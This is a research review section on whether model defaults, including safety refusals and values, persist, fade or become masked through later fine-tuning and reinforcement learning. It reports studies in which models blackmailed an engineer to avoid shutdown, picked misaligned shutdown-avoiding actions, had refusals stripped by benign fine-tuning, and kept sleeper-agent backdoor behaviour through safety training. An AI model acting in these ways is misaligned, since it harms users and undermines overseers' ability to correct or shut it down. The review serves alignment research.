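Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, point out that standard inoculation attaches the instruction to every example, so the model never sees the wanted behaviour without the instruction. Their version, stratified inoculation, needs a small set of examples free of the unwanted behaviour. These clean examples have a variety of ordinary prompts, and the rest have the inoculation instruction. In the main experiments, 5% of the data was clean, and the researchers repeated those examples until they made up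 a quarter of the examples seen in training. This reduced leakage about as much as using distinct clean examples for 25% or 50% of the data.

The experiments covered six combinations of traits, such as French as the wanted trait and capital letters as the unwanted one, on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Stratified inoculation led to less leakage than the standard method in all six and kept more of the wanted behaviour on average. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three cases that involved harmful advice. Standard inoculation with the same repetition of clean examples did less well, so repetition alone does not explain the gains.

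Leakage rises substantially if some of the supposedly clean examples contain the unwanted behaviour, because the model then learns it under ordinary prompts. Mistaking clean examples for bad ones does little harm. Even without mistakes, average leakage was higher than in a model trained only on clean data, and the inoculation instruction still produced the behaviour. Replacing half of the bad answers under that instruction with clean ones roughly halved the instruction's effect.

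Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with an adapter trained only on the unwanted trait. They freeze this adapter and keep it attached while a second adapter is trained on the mixed data, then discard the first. This resembles preventative steering, which adds a persona vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it later. The frozen adapter contains only the trait, with no request or permission, so its success favours the surprise explanation over the permission one.

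An adapter also works when an instruction can't bring out the behaviour. In one test, the training answers were in French encoded with a cipher the model did not know. Inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher, while models trained with inoculation adapters learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher. Across nine setups, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits and left far fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting, but it also suppressed more of the wanted behaviour. A variant that kept nearly all the wanted behaviour had substantially more of those triggers. The confidence intervals were too wide to show how much any version improves on the best earlier method.

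## Whether a trained default survives later training

Developers usually keep training a model after it has the character they want, for example on mathematics or tool use, and after release a customer may fine-tune it on legal documents or support tickets. Little of this later data concerns the model's existing defaults, but it can still change them. This is a problem when a company relies on its model to refuse dangerous requests, but welcome when the training removes a mannerism the company dislikes.

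### Four outcomes

Suppose an accounting firm fine-tunes the model that mentions the sea in 35% of its ordinary answers, using thousands of bookkeeping questions. If the rate is still about 35% afterwards, the default has persisted. If the rate has dropped to 1%, the default may have faded, leaving the model much like one that never had it. It may instead be masked, meaning it no longer shows but is very easily brought back. Or another habit, such as steering every answer towards tax, may have replaced it.

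Counting answers can't separate a faded default from a masked one, because both give a rate of 1%. Retraining can. A tester trains the model on sea examples again and counts how many it needs to get back to 35%. The tester then does the same with a control that has had the bookkeeping training but never the sea training, and calculates

savings = 1 − (examples the model needs / examples the control needs)

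Suppose the control needs 1,000 examples to learn the default. If the model relearns it in 50, the savings are 95% and the default was masked. If relearning takes 900, the savings are 10% and the default had mostly faded. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own forgetting in much the same way in the 1880s, by testing how quickly he could relearn lists of syllables.

| Outcome | Rate of the old behaviour | Relearning, compared with the control | Rate of a rival behaviour |
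|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | About 35% | Already there | Low |
| Fades | About 1% | About as slow | Low |
| Masked | About 1% | Much faster | Low or high |
| Replaced | About 1% | As slow or slower | High |

Prompting a model with a cue for the old default is a quicker test of whether it survives than retraining, but both tests need a comparison with a model that was never trained to have that default. Almost any model will mention the sea when given a prompt about a sailor, for example. A default can also persist on one kind of prompt and disappear on another. If a model showed the default nearly 100% of the time before later training, the rate may barely change even when the default has weakened, and only a harder test, such as including counter-evidence in the prompt, would reveal the loss.

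Most experiments only compare how often a default behaviour appears before and after later training. These comparisons can show that a default persisted, but they often don't show what happened to one that didn't.

### Tendencies from pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI seen early in training still affects a model after it has become an assistant. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other. In the test, the models chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding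 a shutdown.

Before any assistant training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, the model with bad examples 51% and the model with good examples 9%. The good examples also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Under a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model now chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. In log-odds, the gap between them shrank from 2.1 before post-training to about 1.7 after it. The two gaps were measured with different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but most of the difference survived.

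By contrast, the model trained on the bad examples was less misaligned than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Whatever the reason, post-training doesn't simply weaken a tendency from pretraining. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, used one training run per condition, and measured choices between two written options, which differs from ordinary conversation.

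In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues found that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when they are trained further, an effect they called elasticity. Tice and colleagues report that the influence of pretraining seemed to grow with the size of the model and the amount of data.

Anthropic has since described something similar in a commercial model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that nearly all the safety training consisted of chats, so when the test gave the model tools and a job to do, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one such test when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.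 Later training had therefore replaced the pretrained default in chats, but the default persisted in settings that the training didn't cover.

### Midtraining and grafted beliefs

Developers can try to fill such gaps by adding documents about good behaviour late in pretraining or in midtraining. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a small Claude model, and the versions trained on the documents stayed better behaved than the others throughout. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents.

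The benefit was much less durable in a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that another team had midtrained on constitutional documents. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) tracked the model's blackmail rate through the later training stages and compared it with that of a control given the same training without the documents.

| Stage | Control | Trained on the documents | Documents grafted on afterwards |
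|---|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | 19% | 0% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

With 400 samples per model, the gap of 5.5 points after supervised fine-tuning could be due to chance. The gap of 12.5 points after reinforcement learning probably isn't, so some of the effect survived. The first row comes from the other team's tests, so comparing it with the later rows is less exact. Later training also raised blackmail in the control, which suggests that this training actively counteracted the documents' effect rather than just diluting it.

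The last column shows the method that Nutter and colleagues were testing, which they call grafting. They take the change in weights that the documents cause in a base model and add it to a version that has already finished post-training:

grafted weights = base weights + change from the documents + change from post-training

Because the two changes never interact during training, a developer can try out new documents without repeating all of post-training. A successful graft shows that the finished assistant can still hold the belief, which suggests that the order of training caused the loss in the middle column. It doesn't show that the belief would survive post-training, because the graft doesn't test that interaction. Nobody retrained the middle model to see how quickly its good behaviour would return, so it is unclear whether the behaviour had faded or was masked.

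In a smaller experiment, Nutter and colleagues midtrained Qwen3-14B to care about animal welfare and then trained it on 200,000 chat and technical examples. Afterwards, the model scored 46 out of 100 for how clearly its answers showed this value, compared with 29 for a control and 72 for a graft. If the graft's score reflects the value's original strength, the model had lost about 60% of the effect.

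Grafting factual beliefs onto a finished model disturbed it less than training it on them directly. Finished Qwen3-14B assistants trained directly on documents about invented companies and habits also came to treat well-known fiction as fact. They gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% for grafted models and 1% for the original. In the open OLMo 3 family, one graft made before assistant training worked at every later stage tested. Nutter and colleagues infer that beliefs from documents are largely independent of what post-training changes. The result was different for bad medical advice, a habit learned in chat format. Grafting it produced almost no emergent misalignment at normal strength (0.13%), but the rate rose to 15.8% when the researchers tripled the size of the change.

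### A default that 164 examples reversed

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how much opposition a midtrained motive can withstand. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. It then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

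Baines and colleagues repeated the last stage but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the cheapest crew won. The rate fell from 90% to 13%. In a model midtrained to seek profit, the same share of opposing examples cut profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%.

Yet the reversed model could still recite the charter, and in conversation it endorsed the rules about as often as before. A tester who only asked the model about its principles would have concluded that the default had persisted. The later training had not fully replaced the charter in the model's choices either, because the model abandoned it more readily when following it required a greater sacrifice. Like the animal-welfare value, the charter may have kept some influence that a little retraining could restore, but the experiment didn't test this.

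### From supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

Commercial assistants usually go through supervised fine-tuning and then a great deal of reinforcement learning. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a forum post published by Google DeepMind in June 2026, suggests that Gemini's safety behaviour comes largely from the first stage. DeepMind's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them Gemini's supervised fine-tuning, but no further training. The team then compared them with the released models on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, a programming task that invites cheating and 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

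The two kinds of model scored very similarly across these tests. The team had not expected this, and they don't claim that it holds for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. Reinforcement learning could still have changed some habits, since increases and decreases can cancel within a score. But the simplest reading is that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning set most of these defaults, which then persisted through reinforcement learning.

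A default can be hard to remove even when researchers know which training stage it comes from. In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind examined traits that the fine-tuned Gemini had but other models didn't, including negative emotion and confusion about the date. Removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly badly.

Reinforcement learning can change defaults when its rewards are relevant to them, as OpenAI's goblins showed. OpenAI has also tried to do this deliberately. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests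 of alignment and benefit, by an average of 9.1 percentage points.

To test whether the improvement would last, the team fine-tuned both the model and a version from before reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
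| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned the bad advice, but it spread much less in the second. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that the comparison can't show whether the beneficial traits caused the difference or whether any long run of reinforcement learning would have had the same effect. A smaller fall in score can also be misleading when models start from different scores, because the same change in log-odds lowers a score near the top of the scale by less than one near the middle.

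### Fine-tuning after release

Customers who fine-tune a finished assistant usually don't want to change its character, but fine-tuning often weakens its refusal of harmful requests anyway. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, the models complied with up to 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10% after similar training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems also weakened refusal substantially in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than openly harmful data did.

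The loss looks more like masking than fading. Guo and colleagues traced it through the network by comparing, at each layer, the scores for words that open a refusal with those for words that open a compliant answer:

margin = highest score for a refusal word − highest score for a compliance word

In the original model, the refusal score rose above the compliance score near the output, so the model refused. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the model complied. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that take spoken input, where fine-tuning suppressed refusals but left the detection of harm intact.

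Training on a few safety examples also quickly restored refusal, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved compliance without any training. The effect of the phrase is weak evidence that the earlier refusal training survived, because such a phrase would nudge nearly any model towards refusing. Rapid recovery from a few examples is stronger evidence, and comparison with a control model that had never learned to refuse would strengthen it further.

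Earlier work on "spurious forgetting" suggested that a model can score much worse on a task while keeping most of the underlying knowledge. The refusal experiments extend this idea to behaviour. Developers may be relieved if a few examples can restore a masked safeguard, but they also have reason to worry that equally little training may restore a bad habit that seemed to be gone.

### Why some defaults last

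Perhaps the simplest explanation for persistence is that later training often gives a model no reason to change. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, put this mathematically for reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, such as a correct sum. They consider an idealised model that maximises its success rate, less a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. Training then multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by a weight

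w = e^(success rate/β)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. For any trait, such as refusing or mentioning the sea, it follows that

change in the trait's rate = covariance of the trait with w / average of w

If a trait is equally common in right and wrong answers, its covariance with correctness is zero, and training the model to answer correctly doesn't change how often the trait appears. Suppose a model doing sums mentions the sea in 35% of its right answers and 35% of its wrong ones. The rate stays at 35% however good the model gets at sums. If the model instead mentions the sea in 45% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, the overall rate rises towards 45% as it learns to answer everything correctly.

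Real networks share weights between tasks, so training on sums can still affect answers about other subjects. However, Cho and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models trained this way on mathematics or code kept or improved their safety on five sets of harmful requests. The supervised models they used for comparison came from other developers and were trained on different data, so the two groups differed in more than training method.

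Supervised fine-tuning on outside answers, by contrast, can weaken a default even when nobody chose the answers for that purpose. None of the accounting firm's bookkeeping answers mentions the sea, so each one makes sea talk slightly less likely in that setting. Harmless fine-tuning may weaken refusal for a similar reason, since nearly all its examples show an assistant complying. Guo and colleagues found that examples chosen for their conflict with safety training did no more damage than random ones, which fits better with an effect of the whole dataset than with an effect of a few bad examples.

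In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave only when a trigger was present and found that the behaviour outlasted safety training. The same reasoning helps explain this result. If the trigger never appears during safety training, that training has little opportunity to correct the behaviour it triggers. Researchers have since found that ordinary remedies for emergent misalignment can similarly leave behaviour tied to cues, even when nobody planted a trigger. A true default is more exposed to later training than a triggered behaviour, because it appears in the ordinary contexts that later training covers.

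A second explanation is that some training changes only a shallow part of the model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer and depends on a small share of the weights. This explains refusal well, because refusal typically depends on how an answer begins. It less obviously applies to a tone or persona, which shows in every sentence.

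The third explanation is that a model returns towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining supplied most of its examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* attributes elasticity to that imbalance. But quantity can't be all that matters, because 164 examples were enough to overturn the effect of charter documents totalling 190 million tokens. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2% when good examples appeared only in the last 1% of base training, and 13.2% when about ten times as much of this material was spread through the whole of training.

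Of the three explanations, the absence of pressure explains the most cases, including Claude's lapse outside chat and the survival of Gemini's defaults. Shallowness is needed to explain how quickly refusal disappears and returns. Inertia may still contribute when later training is unrelated to the trait. Elasticity describes this situation, but the charter experiment did not test it.

### How much each method disturbs

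Training a model on its own answers should disturb its habits less than training it on somebody else's, if its answers already contain those habits. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found this effect for skills in *RL's Razor*. They trained dozens of copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own answers, or supervised fine-tuning. At the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning left older skills almost unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning caused considerable forgetting.

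The best predictor of forgetting was the divergence between the old and new models' answers on the *new* task, using the same measure D as in context distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues examined this further in a small image network that had to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different sets of labels were correct. Divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting there and 71% in the language models. When the researchers used supervised training with the correct labels closest to what the network already produced, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from staying close to the original model, which it tends to do because it trains on the model's own attempts.

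Later studies give stronger evidence that training on a model's own answers reduces forgetting than that forgetting rises with divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, and with supervised training on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with each correlation based on six results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on a large Qwen model's answers caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own answers were presumably more like the large model's.

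Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute the general claim that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. They argue that earlier tests used old or narrow tasks that the models might already have known. On a sequence of five recent tasks, including navigation and financial charts, reinforcement learning also caused substantial forgetting in models that handle both images and text. They object to the law that predicts forgetting from how much a model's answers change on the new task, because a model can stay close to its old answers on that task and still drift on earlier ones. Developers who want to protect earlier behaviour therefore need to measure divergence on the earlier tasks.

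In a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the original internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning but learned the new task more slowly. Supervised fine-tuning can also be made less destructive. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cites evidence that a low learning rate helps somewhat. Another option is to mix in old examples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model, if a share λ of the training data shows the old behaviour, the ideal result of supervised training keeps that behaviour at a rate of λ. With no old examples, the rate goes to zero.

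These studies mostly measured skills, and a model can keep its skills while its character changes. Only one experiment here compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a motive, and reinforcement learning preserved the motive less well. Baines and colleagues taught a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model the shipping task with examples that fitted both motives. After supervised fine-tuning, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following choices by 34 points over a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, it raised them by only 8 points, and both the midtrained model and the control mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.
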